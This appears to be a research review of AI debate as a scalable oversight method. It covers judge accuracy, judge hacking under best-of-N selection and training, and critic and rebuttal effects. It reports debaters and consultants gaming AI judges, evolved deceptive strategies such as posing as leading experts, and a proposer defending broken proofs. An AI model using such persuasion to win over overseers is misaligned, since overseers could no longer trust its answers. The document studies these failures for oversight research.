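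*More Convincing, Not More Correct* (2026), a study of self-play against AI judges, reports the share of wrong answers that the judge accepts and the gap between the judge's score and true accuracy. Both measure proposer hacking well, but they would miss critic hacking. After critic hacking, the judge in the example accepts only 5% of wrong answers and the gap is negative. A judge can also make many errors when the gap is zero. At the start of the example, 60% of answers are correct and the judge accepts 60%, but it misjudges 240 answers. The gap is zero because the judge wrongly accepts as many answers as it wrongly rejects.

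The reward used in training may differ from all these win rates. In Kenton and colleagues' runs, it was the average of eight votes, minus penalties for bad formatting or excessive length. A proposer that got five of the eight votes in every debate would win them all by majority, but its reward would be only 0.625. The reward may also rise just because the model has learned to stay within the word limit.

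### Comparing honesty with lying on the same question

Pallavi Sudhir, Kaunismaa and Panickssery argue in *A Benchmark for Scalable Oversight Mechanisms* (2025) that judge accuracy is the wrong measure of an oversight method. They imagine a method called OpenTrust, in which a model chooses an answer and the judge always believes it. They had Claude 3.5 Sonnet choose answers to a sample of school mathematics problems, and it was right more than 90% of the time. A judge who always believed it would be just as accurate without checking any answers.

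They propose measuring how much better a model does by telling the truth than by lying. Their agent score difference is

ASD = ln p(true) − ln p(false)

p(true) is the probability that the judge gives to the correct answer when the model argues for it. p(false) is the probability that the judge gives to the wrong answer when the model argues for that one instead, on the same question. The two come from separate runs, so they need not add up to 1. If they are 0.8 and 0.6, the ASD is about 0.29. Under OpenTrust both are 1 and the ASD is 0, which correctly reflects that the method gives the model no reason to be honest.

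When two identical debaters speak simultaneously, both runs produce the same debate, so p(false) is 1 − p(true) and the ASD adds no information beyond the judge's score. The ASD is more useful for comparing debate with methods that have only one player. In their experiments, Pallavi Sudhir and colleagues replaced the logarithms with squared errors to avoid infinite values, which simplifies the ASD to 2 × [p(true) − p(false)].

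The ASD seems particularly well suited to open-proposal training because it compares a right and a wrong answer to the same question, much as the training algorithm does. The acceptance rates in the confusion matrix compare answers to different questions. Kenton and colleagues pointed out in 2024 that the questions a model gets wrong are probably harder than average, so a judge may accept more wrong answers partly because those questions are harder to judge.

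The metric's main weakness is that it requires telling the model to lie. Untrained models may lie poorly on request, so their ASD may overstate the advantage of honesty. An average can also hide rare failures, and Pallavi Sudhir and colleagues suggest looking at the worst cases as well.

### What to put on the horizontal axis

A Goodhart curve also needs a measure of optimization pressure. In best-of-N experiments, the obvious choice is N, because the experimenter can set it exactly and separately for each player. But N measures pressure on the judge only if the judge's scores determine which sample is kept. In their 2024 study, Kenton and colleagues had the debater model pick the most persuasive of four arguments. Raising N in that setup would optimize the arguments for the debater model's assessment of persuasiveness, which may differ from the judge's.

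Training steps are easy to record but hard to compare across methods. In the 2026 runs, Kenton and colleagues trained debate at a quarter of the single-player baseline's learning rate, and only about half of each debate batch trained the proposer to write solutions. A hundred steps therefore probably changed the proposer much less in debate than in the baseline. If the baseline's accuracy peaks first, part of the reason may be that its proposer learns more per step.

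An Elo rating measures how persuasive a debater actually is, so it lets us compare different optimization methods. However, it depends on the judge and on the other debaters in the tournament. It is also misleading when the points on a plot are different models. A larger model may be more persuasive and also know more, so a rise in judge accuracy from a small model to a large one doesn't show that optimizing either one would raise accuracy. Comparing checkpoints of a single model, or the same model at different values of N, gives better evidence.

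Pallavi Sudhir and colleagues use a related axis, the expected agent score, which is the average of ln p(true) and ln p(false), weighted by how likely the model is to argue for each answer. In their demonstration on 100 questions, debaters with a higher expected score also had a higher ASD. They take this as a sign that debate will keep encouraging honesty as models improve. But when identical debaters speak simultaneously, p(true) determines both quantities. If p(true) is above one half and the model always argues for the answer with the higher score, the expected score is ln p(true) and the ASD is ln p(true) − ln[1 − p(true)]. Both rise with p(true), so the positive trend is partly built into the definitions.

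The experimenter can still use KL divergence, but has to calculate it separately for each player. Even when both players share one set of weights, training may change how the model writes critiques much more than how it writes solutions. The critic's divergence also depends on the proposals it responds to, so it can change when only the proposer has changed.

Whichever measure the experimenter chooses, the proposer and the critic can be under different amounts of pressure, so the results form a surface with one axis for each player's pressure. A separately optimized rebuttal round adds another dimension. Arcadia Alignment mapped part of such a surface by varying the proposer's and the critic's number of samples independently. A single curve follows one path across the surface, and its shape can depend on the path. For example, accuracy might rise and then fall if only the proposer is optimized,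 but keep rising if pressure on both players grows together.

Self-play training produces only one sequence of proposer and critic pairings, and the experimenter doesn't directly control how strong each player is along the way. Matches between saved checkpoints can measure the win rate and judge accuracy for other pairings, because both change when a proposer meets a different critic. These matches can't show how proposer accuracy depends on the critic, since the proposer has already written its answer when the critic replies. To find out how the critic's strength affects the answers a proposer learns to give, the experimenter has to train the proposer again with a weaker or stronger critic, which takes far more compute than replaying saved checkpoints.

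## First measurements: assigned answers on reading comprehension, 2023 to 2025

Between 2023 and 2025, researchers made the first plots of judge accuracy against the persuasiveness of AI debaters. Most of these curves rose, meaning the judge picked the right answer more often as the debaters got better at winning. The models were far weaker than today's, and nearly all the positive results came from a single set of reading-comprehension questions, so this work is now mainly of historical interest. It still helps explain what can make a curve rise.

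### Hidden stories and checked quotations

The questions come from QuALITY, a dataset of multiple-choice questions about long texts. One group answered each question with no time limit, and another had only 45 seconds with the text. Khan and colleagues kept questions that everyone in the first group got right and fewer than half of the second group did. They used only science-fiction stories, mostly from the 1950s to the 1970s, which their judges were unlikely to know. They cut the four options to two, the correct answer and the most tempting wrong one.

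Both debaters can read the story, which is typically about 7,000 tokens (words or parts of words) long. The judge sees only the question, the two answers and the debate, so it knows less about the story than the debaters do, even when all three are the same model. To stop a debater from inventing a plot that suits its answer, a program checks each quotation against the story and marks exact matches as verified. The judge is instructed to trust only verified quotations.

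Judge accuracy fell when Khan and colleagues removed the quotations and left only the debaters' arguments, but rose well above its normal level, with both present, when they left only the quotations. The arguments therefore helped the wrong side more than the right one, and the judge found the correct answer mainly through quotations it could rely on.

### Accuracy and persuasiveness rise together

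Khan and colleagues made 20 debaters from four language models by applying different amounts of selection to their arguments. In best-of-N, a model wrote up to 32 versions of an argument. A second model, which like the judge had not read the story, saw each version next to a placeholder reply from the other side. The version that made this model most confident in the debater's answer went into the debate. In the other method, critique and refinement, a critic that had read the story suggested improvements and the debater rewrote its argument. Both methods made debaters more persuasive, but best-of-N worked better for the same number of model calls. With GPT-4-Turbo, the gains from best-of-N stopped at about 16 versions, possibly because the debater with 32 versions used a setting that made its outputs more random.

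Each debater's Elo rating came from a tournament on 291 questions. Each debater then debated a copy of itself on 400 different questions, and GPT-4-Turbo judged both sets of debates. The judge's verdicts were more accurate when the debaters had higher ratings. Every model was more persuasive when arguing for the correct answer, and this advantage was larger for models with higher ratings. The trend also held with Claude 2.1 and GPT-3.5-Turbo as judges.

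Part of the trend comes from comparing different models, since the choice of language model affected a debater's rating more than the amount of selection did. When Khan and colleagues plotted only the best-of-N versions of Claude 2.1 and GPT-4-Turbo, accuracy still rose with the win rate. Arnesen and colleagues nevertheless consider the trend ambiguous among debaters at GPT-4's level, where one would first expect a plateau.

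The experimenters also discarded arguments outside a range of 70 to 150 words, because early tests showed that AI judges preferred longer arguments even when they were worse. Without that limit, some of the gain in Elo would probably have come from length alone.

Another check, which used GPT-4-Base instead of GPT-4-Turbo to select the best-of-N arguments, gives some evidence about judge hacking. GPT-4-Turbo's verdicts became less accurate, and accuracy rose less clearly with persuasiveness. If best-of-N had mainly found arguments that exploited GPT-4-Turbo's particular errors, the change should have made its verdicts more accurate. This suggests that selection was finding better arguments more than it was exploiting those errors. However, GPT-4-Base had a strong bias towards whichever answer came first, so it may just have been bad at selecting.

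The team then recruited people as judges. After training and filtering, 21 of them judged 47 questions, with these results for the most persuasive debaters and consultants:

| Judge | No help | Consultancy | Debate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Language model | 48% | 54% | 76% |
| People | 60% | 78% | 88% |

People were less accurate when judging two weaker debaters, so accuracy seems to rise with persuasiveness for human judges too. But those two debaters produced very similar results, although their Elo ratings from AI judges were 139 points apart. How well a debater persuades language models may therefore be a poor guide to how well it persuades people. Nobody had selected arguments for their effect on people, so the experiment could not show whether debaters would learn to exploit human weaknesses. Liu and colleagues' 2026 study of rhetorical tricks comes closer to testing that.

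Khan and colleagues also read every case in which a human judge chose the wrong answer. In 67% of the mistaken debate verdicts, the debater with the correct answer had chosen its quotations badly. Honest debaters were still making mistakes that were easy to fix, which helps explain why optimization improved accuracy. This benefit should shrink as debaters approach the best available case for the truth.

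### Why the advice was to optimize Elo

Khan and colleagues advise researchers to tune debaters for Elo because judge accuracy is inflated when the debater assigned the wrong answer concedes. Suppose that debater concedes in 20% of debates, all of which the judge gets right, and the judge is right in 75% of the others. Accuracy is then 80%. If a better prompt stops the concessions and changes nothing else, accuracy drops to 75%, and someone tuning for accuracy would reject the better prompt.

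A debater that always conceded when arguing for the wrong answer would give the judge 100% accuracy. But this would be useless on a question whose answer neither the judge nor the model knew, because the model could not tell when to concede. Small changes can affect how often models concede. When the team reworded part of the consultant's prompt, the model conceded on an extra 3% of the questions. Critique and refinement also increased concessions, because the critic sometimes asked the side defending the wrong answer for improvements it could not make.

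One reason for choosing QuALITY was that a long story usually contains lines that seem to support a tempting wrong answer. On many factual or mathematical questions, a model struggles to build any persuasive case for a wrong answer. Tuning for Elo keeps the answer key out of the optimization, as a Goodhart curve requires.

### The falling curve for consultancy

In consultancy, where a single player defends an assigned answer, Khan and colleagues got the opposite result. As N increased, consultants defending wrong answers gained more than those defending right ones, and judge accuracy fell. They attribute this to chat models already arguing well for the truth, so optimization helps more when the models argue for a falsehood.

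Arnesen and colleagues object that the judge in this experiment agreed with consultants far too often, siding with the strongest ones more than 90% of the time. Julian Michael, a co-author of the paper, repeated the point in a 2024 talk, *Empirical Progress on Debate*.

Some arithmetic shows why this matters. Let a be the share of correct answers that the judge accepts from the consultant, and b the share of wrong answers it accepts. Since the consultant defends each kind half of the time,

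win rate = (a + b)/2

judge accuracy = (a + 1 − b)/2

At a win rate of 90%, a and b add up to 1.8. Since a cannot exceed 1, b must be at least 0.8, and accuracy can be no higher than 60%. At a win rate of 100%, accuracy is exactly 50%. A consultant that wins this often must therefore leave the judge's accuracy close to chance, whatever arguments it makes. Debate has no such limit, because only one of the two players can win.

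The falling curve is still a real finding. The judge was an off-the-shelf GPT-4-Turbo, and its tendency to agree with almost everything is the kind of weakness that a model under optimization would exploit. But the curve doesn't show whether consultancy would do as badly with a judge that is less easily persuaded, so it is weak evidence for the benefit of having an opponent.

### Training debaters to win

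In the earliest experiment in this group, Ansh Radhakrishnan (2023) used reinforcement learning to train versions of Claude 2 on 1,586 QuALITY questions (*Anthropic Fall 2023 Debate Progress Update*). Each debater wrote a single argument without seeing its opponent's. Its zero-sum reward was the judge's score for its own answer minus the score for the other answer. Later checkpoints won more debates, and adding best-of-N selection increased their ratings further.

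In some runs Radhakrishnan also trained the judge, using the correct answers. Over 50 training steps, its accuracy on 500 new questions rose from 73.1% to 77.7%. A judge that saw no arguments stayed at about 67% despite similar training, so the first judge had learned something about evaluating debates. These figures average over all the debaters, whose Elo ratings had no strong effect on accuracy. The improvement came mainly from training the judge, which requires an answer key. Radhakrishnan thought the models of the time were probably too weak to show an effect of debater strength. As a better test, the update proposes training a judge on tasks with known answers, freezing it, and then training debaters against it on a new task.

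In 2024, Arnesen and colleagues also used QuALITY, but with a frozen judge. The judge was GPT-4-Turbo, which they first fine-tuned on people's verdicts from earlier debates and consultancies. Before fine-tuning, it agreed with consultants 72% of the time and was overconfident. Afterwards, answers to which it gave a 70% chance were right about 70% of the time. Their debater was a much smaller model, Llama 3 with 8 billion parameters, which they trained first to imitate earlier debates and then to win.

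To train it to win, they modified direct preference optimization (DPO) to take account of how much better one response is than another, as well as which is better. If the judge's confidence in the debater's answer is C₀ after one speech and C₁ after another, their method trains the model to prefer the first speech with probability

P = 1 / (1 + e^(−7(C₀ − C₁)))

Confidences of 0.80 and 0.60 give a preference of 80%, while 0.61 and 0.60 give only 52%. The model therefore learns a lot from a large difference and almost nothing from a small one, which may be noise.

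They also had to score speeches from the middle of a debate. In the first of two turns, the model wrote two alternative speeches for the same side. It then wrote two alternative continuations of each, which produced four complete debates. A first-turn speech's score was the judge's average confidence over the two debates that contained it. Each debate gave the model three pairs of speeches to learn from, for a total of 7,512 pairs in each of the two rounds of training.

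On 433 new questions, judges were 4 percentage points more accurate with fully trained debaters than with debaters that had only imitated earlier debates, a difference very unlikely to be due to chance (p < 10⁻⁶). Over the same training, the model's win rate against an average checkpoint rose from 31% to 67%.

The gain in persuasiveness was much larger than the gain in accuracy. The trained model beat its starting version in 82.5% of debates, which corresponds to a lead of about 269 Elo points. If judge accuracy rose from 75% to 79%, which would fit its average of 77% across all checkpoints, the Elo formula implies that the model's rating for defending correct answers gained only about 39 points more than its rating for defending wrong ones. Training would then have improved the model's defence of wrong answers almost as much as its defence of correct ones.

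Consultancy again did worse than debate, but the contrast was less dramatic with a better judge. Accuracy still rose during debate training, but during consultancy training it showed no clear trend, whereas before it had fallen. The judge sided with the consultant 36% of the time at the start and about half the time after training. At these win rates, the highest accuracy arithmetically possible was 86% at the start and 100% at the end, so this limit can't explain the lack of improvement.

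The two kinds of training also had different effects on how the models quoted the story. The trained debater quoted 96% more words than its starting version. The trained consultant seemed to quote less, and almost everything it quoted in its second speech repeated the first. Arnesen and colleagues then had GPT-4o, which had played no part in the training, judge the same models. Win rates under GPT-4o and the original judge had a correlation of 0.98 across the debaters but only 0.51 across the consultants. This suggests that the debater learned more general skills, while the consultant learned habits that appealed to one particular judge, which is an early sign of judge hacking.

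Most of debate's advantage seems to have come from letting the judge compare the evidence for both sides, rather than from rebuttals. This was surprising, since Irving and colleagues had expected debate to work because a liar's opponent can expose the lie. In one comparison, the judge saw speeches for both answers from consultants who had never seen each other's arguments, and was right 75% of the time, compared with 77% for debate. Single-turn debates, which leave no room for a reply, also produced verdicts as accurate as those of two-turn debates.

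The results are more encouraging on difficult questions, the roughly one third on which the debater preferred the wrong answer before training. The judge was right on 65.7% of these, compared with 82.5% of the rest, and its accuracy rose with debater skill in both groups. So the correct answer's advantage did not come only from the debater arguing better for the answer it already preferred.

### Evolving strategies for persuasion or for truth

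Reedi and colleagues compared the two goals directly in 2025. They evolved written instructions for how to argue, without changing the models' weights. They started with 35 instructions in seven categories, such as rationality, emotional appeal and deception. In each of 20 generations, a tournament ranked the instructions, the worse half of each category dropped out, and a language model wrote variations on the rest. One version of the tournament rewarded instructions for winning debates, and the other ranked pairs of instructions by Truth Elo, which measures how well they help the judge and requires an answer key. The debaters and the judge were all Qwen 2.5 models, with 7, 32 or 72 billion parameters.

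The main measure was the generalization gap, which is accuracy on the training questions minus accuracy on new ones. Evolution for persuasion gave a smaller gap than evolution for truth in 10 of 12 conditions, by up to 13.94 percentage points. The largest difference came from the smallest model, with only three training questions and three test questions. With 100 questions, persuasion's gap was smaller by 0.59 points for the smallest model and 3.18 for the largest, but larger by 1.61 for the middle one. A smaller gap is not very surprising, because instructions that evolve without an answer key have less opportunity to overfit to it. A more relevant result is that persuasion often matched or beat the truth objective on new questions without ever using the answer key.

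They also report a correlation of 0.892 between a strategy's Elo rating and judge accuracy on new questions, from a run with the smallest model and ten questions. This probably overstates the relationship among serious debaters, because the plot includes control strategies that the experimenters evolved to lose, and a few very bad debaters can produce a strong correlation by themselves.

In an example run with 100 questions, rational strategies led for most of the 20 generations, but deceptive ones overtook them in the last two. By then the deceptive instructions told debaters to pose as leading experts and to claim that everyone agreed with them. We can't tell from one run whether accuracy would have fallen if evolution had continued, but a shift like this might appear shortly before accuracy peaks. Reedi and colleagues advise against optimizing for persuasion alone, because it can encourage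 deception.

### Results without a hidden text

Because the story is hidden, the judge makes mistakes from lack of information, which a stronger debater can correct by supplying the right quotation. But a person supervising a more capable AI may have all the relevant information and still be unable to follow the reasoning. More persuasive debaters might not help that person follow it, and could make it harder.

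Khan and colleagues had tried debates without hidden information before settling on QuALITY. On nine of ten datasets, a GPT-4 judge of debates between GPT-4 debaters did worse than the best methods that used no debate. In 2024, Kenton and colleagues tested debate more systematically on tasks with and without a hidden article, using five debaters that ranged from the small Gemma 7B to Gemini Pro 1.5 with best-of-4 selection. All five argued more successfully for the correct answer than for the wrong one. On the hidden-article tasks, stronger debaters made the judge more accurate. On the other tasks, which included mathematics, logic and science, the debaters' ratings were closer together and accuracy changed little. The judge could use its own knowledge on those tasks and rely less on the debate.

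In Kenton and colleagues' experiments, best-of-4 selection appeared to raise Elo without significantly raising accuracy. They call this a mildly negative sign, since best-of-N is meant to imitate training. The test was weak because it used only four samples and the debater model, not the judge, chose between them. But the result makes the steep curve on QuALITY look less typical.

### How hard the experiments pushed

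Choosing from 16 samples gives about 1.8 nats of KL divergence per argument by the best-of-N formula, or roughly 5.5 nats over a three-round debate. That is about half of the 10 nats at which OpenAI typically saw reinforcement learning begin to harm the true objective. The GPT-4-Turbo debater with 16 samples was 141 Elo points ahead of Claude 2.1 without best-of-N selection, so it would win about 69% of their debates.

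Some readers of the 2024 study were surprised that its title referred to more persuasive models, since nobody had trained the models against the judge. In online discussion, the authors replied that best-of-N selection using the judge's own preferences reasonably approximates a moderate amount of reinforcement learning, though they accepted that real training could apply much more pressure. One of them said they would not have been surprised if people who knew the judge was a language model had found strategies strange enough to break the link between persuasiveness and accuracy.

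The approximation seems fair for small amounts of training, and the rise in accuracy that Arnesen and colleagues found with actual training supports it. But their training was also brief, and a penalty kept the model close to its starting point. None of these experiments continued until accuracy peaked, so they show that accuracy can rise at first but give little idea of where the rise stops.

Because these experiments assign the answers, they also can't measure proposer accuracy, which matters most if debate is to be a training method. Kenton and colleagues came closest, by re-analysing their debates as if one player had chosen its answer. Judges then rejected wrong answers much more often in debate than in consultancy, but they also rejected correct ones somewhat more often. The "chosen" answer, however, was whatever the model gave when asked directly. It was right 88% of the time on the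 hidden-article tasks, and winning or losing debates could not change that figure. In his talk, Michael described this as the main gap in the field. He said debate had made supervisors more accurate, but nobody had yet shown that it could make the models themselves more accurate. Arcadia Alignment later applied best-of-N to proposers that choose their own answers, which makes it possible to measure both.

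## Selecting the most convincing arguments on both sides: the 2026 best-of-N study

Arcadia Alignment's *Debate with self-play best-of-N optimization* (2026) plots proposer accuracy against proposer win rate as selection gets stronger. Each line runs from an unselected proposer to a best-of-20 one. A line that rises to the right means win rate and accuracy improve together, while one that falls to the right is a sign of judge hacking.

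Arcadia Alignment is a team of eight in London that works closely with the alignment team at the UK AI Security Institute, according to Draganov and Robertson (2026) in *learnings from starting an ai safety research team*. Its researchers wanted a way to compare debate formats before anyone pays for reinforcement learning. (Other papers, including the one by Kenton and colleagues, cite the study as Gould et al.)

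### A tree of solutions, critiques and rebuttals

For each question, a debater model writes 50 solutions, 50 critiques of each solution and 20 rebuttals to each critique. A weaker model judges every exchange by answering "yes" or "no" to whether the solution is correct. The researchers read off the probabilities that the judge gives to these two words and calculate

score = P(yes) / [P(yes) + P(no)]

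They treat this score as the proposer's chance of winning. They need a graded score because best-of-N has to rank the solutions. If the judge gave five plain verdicts on each solution instead, many solutions would tie at five out of five.

Once the tree is complete, the researchers can calculate the effect of any amount of selection without generating more text. They work backwards from the last turn. For each critique, they average the scores over its rebuttals, giving more weight to the rebuttals that help the proposer. They then average over the critiques of each solution, giving more weight to those that hurt the proposer. This gives each solution a single value, and the proposer gives more weight to solutions with higher values. Proposer accuracy is the total weight on correct solutions.

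The researchers can vary the strength of selection at each turn, so they can optimize the proposer without optimizing the critic. The critiques also respond to the actual solution, whereas Khan and colleagues selected arguments against a placeholder reply.

### How much weight the best solution gets

Suppose someone draws n solutions at random from a pool of N, putting each one back before the next draw, and keeps the one with the highest score. If rank 1 is the lowest score and rank N the highest, the chance of keeping the solution with rank r is

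P(r) = (r/N)^n − ((r − 1)/N)^n

The first term is the chance that no draw ranks above r, and the second is the chance that every draw ranks below r. Their difference is the chance that the best draw has exactly rank r. For the top solution in a pool of 50, this is 1 − 0.98^n.

| n | Weight on the top solution | Weight on the top five | Effective number of solutions |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2% | 10% | 50 |
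| 10 | 18% | 65% | 9.5 |
| 20 | 33% | 88% | 4.9 |

The last column is 1 divided by the sum of the squared weights. At n = 20, a result based on 50 solutions is about as noisy as one based on five. The measured accuracy on a question changes by 33 percentage points depending on whether its top solution is correct. Arcadia Alignment therefore reports most of its results at n = 10.

Schweisthal, Wang and colleagues (2026) use a slightly different formula in *Efficient Best-of-N policy evaluation for inference-time alignment*. They average over every possible set of n solutions drawn without replacement, which gives an unbiased estimate of what best-of-n would do with fresh samples. The top solution of 50 then gets a weight of 20% at n = 10 and 40% at n = 20, so the version with replacement slightly understates the effect of selection. The selection pressure is light in both versions, since best-of-20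 moves the proposer by at most about 2 nats according to the formula that Beirami and colleagues analysed.

### A small tree worked by hand

The following invented tree has three solutions, with three critiques of each. A is wrong but looks good, B is correct, and C is obviously wrong. The judge's score for each solution alone comes first, followed by its score after each critique.

| Solution | Alone | After each critique | Average critic | Best-of-3 critic |
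|---|---|---|---|---|
| A (wrong) | 0.80 | 0.70, 0.60, 0.20 | 0.50 | 0.32 |
| B (correct) | 0.70 | 0.70, 0.60, 0.50 | 0.60 | 0.53 |
| C (wrong) | 0.40 | 0.40, 0.30, 0.20 | 0.30 | 0.23 |

Without a critic, A ranks first. Best-of-3 selection gives the three solutions weights of 19/27, 7/27 and 1/27 in order of rank. The proposer's accuracy is the weight on B, which is 7/27. Compared with picking at random, accuracy falls from 33% to 26% while the win rate rises from 63% to 76%, so the proposer is hacking the judge.

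Adding a critic, without selecting among its critiques, puts B ahead of A, 0.60 to 0.50. The critic found A's flaw in one of the three critiques, which lowered A's average. B now gets the largest weight, and accuracy rises to 19/27, or 70%.

With best-of-3 selection, the critic presents the most damaging critique of each solution with probability 19/27. A's value becomes (19 × 0.20 + 7 × 0.60 + 1 × 0.70) / 27, or 0.32. The other two values also fall, but the order stays the same. The proposer's win rate drops from 56% to 47%, while its accuracy stays at 70%.

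A stronger critic can change accuracy only by changing the order of the solutions. Suppose the two weaker critiques of A were so poor that they left its score at 0.90. A's average score would then be 0.67, and it would beat B when critiques are not selected. Selecting the most damaging critiques would lower A's score to 0.41 and rank B above A again. Critic selection is therefore most useful when good critiques of a wrong answer are rare.

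### Results in three domains

The main experiments used Claude Sonnet 4.6 as the debater and the open-weight model Qwen3.6-35B as the judge. The 28 questions came from three sources. LiveCodeBench contains competitive programming problems and checks solutions with hidden tests. In ARC-AGI-1, the solver sees a few coloured grids before and after a transformation and must apply the same rule to a new grid. In miniF2F-Lean, the solver must prove mathematical theorems in Lean, a language in which a computer can check every step. Arcadia Alignment chose questions that Sonnet had answered correctly in one to four of eight attempts, to leave room for improvement.

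| Domain | Selecting solutions without a critic | Adding a critic | Adding a rebuttal |
|---|---|---|---|
| LiveCodeBench | Win rate rises, accuracy falls | Removes the fall | Raises accuracy further |
| ARC-AGI-1 | Accuracy rises by about 20 points | Raises accuracy | Raises accuracy further |
| miniF2F-Lean | Some judge hacking | Lowers win rate, raises accuracy | Raises win rate, lowers accuracy |

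The gold score fell most clearly on LiveCodeBench, which supplied only ten questions. Schweisthal and colleagues found a similar pattern when they used a reward model to select among 512 stored answers to each of 1,319 school mathematics problems. As N grew, the reward model's score kept rising, while accuracy peaked and then fell. The fall on LiveCodeBench is therefore unlikely to be due only to the small sample.

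The same amount of selection helped on ARC-AGI-1, even without a critic. This may be because even a weak judge can check a proposed answer against the example grids, whereas it's hard to tell by reading a program whether it will pass every hidden test.

Adding a critic made the judge much harder to hack on LiveCodeBench and Lean. But some of the curves with a critic begin to bend downwards at the strongest selection tested. Arcadia Alignment thinks this may be the start of overoptimization, though the experiments stop too early to tell.

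The rebuttal results don't fit the study's headline claim that deeper debates are more robust to judge hacking. On Lean, adding a rebuttal made the proposer win more often but be right less often. The instructions forbid the proposer to concede, so it has to insist that even a broken proof works. The judge can't run Lean and may have believed the proposer. In code and logic tasks, *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal, 2026) found that rebuttals neither improved nor worsened the verdicts, and that most of the gain came from the critic's opening turn. The critic helped only when it could tell right answers from wrong ones better than the judge could alone. The case for a critic therefore looks stronger than the case for a rebuttal.

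Arcadia Alignment repeated the comparison on 30 randomly chosen questions, excluding only those that Sonnet always or never got right in 50 attempts. The general pattern was the same, though rebuttals helped more on ARC-AGI. It also held with several other debaters and judges, including GPT-5.4-mini as a debater and Gemma4-12b as a judge.

### Extra text and a judge that reasons

A debate contains more text than a single solution, so the gains might have come from the extra computation. To test this, the researchers let the proposer think before answering, for as many tokens as the longest critique and rebuttal combined. This improved accuracy in all three domains, but in two of them selection without a critic still led to overfitting. Debate beat longer thinking on LiveCodeBench and ARC-AGI, but longer thinking was better on Lean, which suggests that the proposer mostly needed more time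 to work out the proof.

This control matches the length of one debate, but the value of each solution comes from up to 1,000 debates (50 critiques with 20 rebuttals each). It therefore rules out the possibility that any single exchange of that length would have been as useful, but the advantage could still come from the number of exchanges.

In another test, the judge could reason before giving its verdict on LiveCodeBench. This is a useful check because most judges in actual training reason first. The researchers sampled the judge eight times per exchange and used the share of "yes" answers as the score. The judge became more reliable when there was no critic, but the other results hardly changed. Sonnet's critiques seem to have helped the judge more than its own reasoning did.

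### Selecting critiques made little difference

Surprisingly, optimizing the critic hardly improved the proposer's accuracy. The researchers varied n for the proposer and m for the critic separately on LiveCodeBench. Without a rebuttal, raising m had a noisy or slightly negative effect. With a rebuttal, it seemed to help a little when n was high. The researchers resampled the questions, solutions and critiques to estimate how much the difference could vary by chance, and the 95% confidence intervals included zero.

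Arcadia Alignment calls this a null result, but acknowledges that the result doesn't settle whether optimizing the critic is useful, unnecessary or harmful. A small benefit would be hard to detect with this method. When n is low, the proposer chooses from so few solutions that even a perfect ranking can't help much. When m is low, the critic has little effect on the ranking, and raising m increases both the possible effect and the noise, because more of the weight falls on a few critiques.

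The unselected critic was also a fairly strong opponent. It was instructed to argue that the solution was wrong, to give a concrete failing input if it could, and never to concede. The study therefore compares a critic that was already hostile with one that was also selected for success.

On five of the ten LiveCodeBench questions, selecting critiques did raise accuracy. Arcadia Alignment attributes this to better counterexamples, since the easiest way to convince the judge is to give an input on which the program fails. Finding such an input was at the limit of the critic's ability, so only some critiques contained one. This resembles the case in the invented tree where good critiques are rare.

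One of these questions asks how many moves a random walk needs on average to visit every point of a tree with N arms, each M steps long, starting from the centre. The proposer guessed the formula NM(NM + N − 1) after checking only that it gave the right answer, 20, for N = 2 and M = 2. One critique tried N = 2 and M = 1, for which the formula gives 6. The critic also calculated 6 but called the match accidental, and the judge still gave the solution a 59% chance of being correct. Another critique calculated 4 for the same case and called the formula wrong, and the judge's score fell to zero.

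The correct value is 5. The first move reaches one end, the second returns to the centre, and from there the walk needs three more moves on average to reach the other end. Both critiques therefore made a mistake, but only the winner's mistake led it to disagree with the formula. The judge was right to reject this solution, but the same critique could have persuaded it to reject a correct program, which would output 5. Selecting for damaging critiques favours any apparent counterexample, so the label "successful" overstates how strongly this example shows that such selection finds the truth.

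On another question, about buying two kinds of machine as cheaply as possible, selecting critiques lowered accuracy. The wrong program used a search method that assumes the cost falls steadily to a minimum and then rises. The critic objected that the cost might not follow this pattern, but it never found an input on which the program failed. In one example, it calculated costs of 9, 7 and 8 for zero, one and two machines of one kind. The correct costs are 9, 10 and 8, which rise before they fall and would have shown that the assumption was wrong, although the program still gets that input right.

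The experimenters had turned off the debaters' hidden reasoning to save money, which probably made such mistakes more common. A critic without private reasoning has to list flaws before checking whether they are real. It often withdraws several before reaching a genuine one, and by then the judge may discount its claims. A critic that can check its calculations first might benefit more from optimization, or might be reliable enough to make selection unnecessary.

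### Averaging over critiques

A follow-up comment on Arcadia Alignment's post distinguishes two ways extra critiques can help. Averaging the judge's scores over many critiques measures the solution more reliably, because the score after a single critique depends partly on luck. Selection focuses on the most damaging critiques. The commenter used the same number of samples for each and found that averaging had a large effect, while selection added almost nothing except on LiveCodeBench with a rebuttal.

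The main results already include the averaging, since the score for an unselected critic in this study is the average over all 50 critiques of a solution. To illustrate the effect of averaging with invented numbers, suppose a correct solution scores 0.6 on average after a critique and a wrong one scores 0.5, with a standard deviation of 0.3 between critiques of the same solution. If the scores follow a bell curve, the correct solution ranks higher only 59% of the time after one critique each, but 95% of the time when the scores are averaged over 50 critiques each.

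This makes the null result less surprising, because if the average over 50 critiques already puts most solutions in the right order, selecting the harshest ones can't improve the ranking much. It also makes the result harder to apply to training, where each exchange normally contains one critique. Averaging eight votes, as Kenton and colleagues did, reduces noise from the judge but not from the choice of critique. Reinforcement learning can average out some of that noise over many updates, though more slowly.

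According to the comment, this kind of averaging beat majority voting by about 20 percentage points. If that is correct, more of the benefit in this study comes from collecting many criticisms of each answer than from the contest between two optimized players.

### Cost and limits

The debater wrote about 52,500 pieces of text for each question, which cost roughly $500 with Sonnet 4.6. Judging them cost about $3 more. At that price, the 28 questions cost around $14,000 for one debater model. Rebuttals make up 95% of the text, so a study of solutions and critiques alone might cost about $25 a question and could use many more questions. A further turn with 20 replies to each rebuttal would raise the cost to roughly $10,000 a question.

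The small number of questions is a serious limitation. With ten LiveCodeBench questions, a protocol that changes one from always wrong to always right raises average accuracy by ten percentage points. The team also did not test how much the results depend on the debaters' instructions.

Arcadia Alignment argues that best-of-10 selection is a strong enough test, even though it uses about as many samples as a single step of reinforcement learning and nobody trains for just one step. The team says selection moved the win rate by more than 20 points, far more than one training step would, and that this was enough to make accuracy fall. This argument holds for a judge working alone. With a critic, the proposer's gains never clearly stopped, so the study doesn't show how much pressure a judge in a debate can withstand. The team suggests that optimizing the critic may start to matter only after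 those gains stop.

Gao and colleagues found similar relationships between proxy and gold scores under best-of-N selection and training, so the researchers expect the slope of their curves to carry over to training better than the height. They acknowledge that the comparison is less straightforward with two players.

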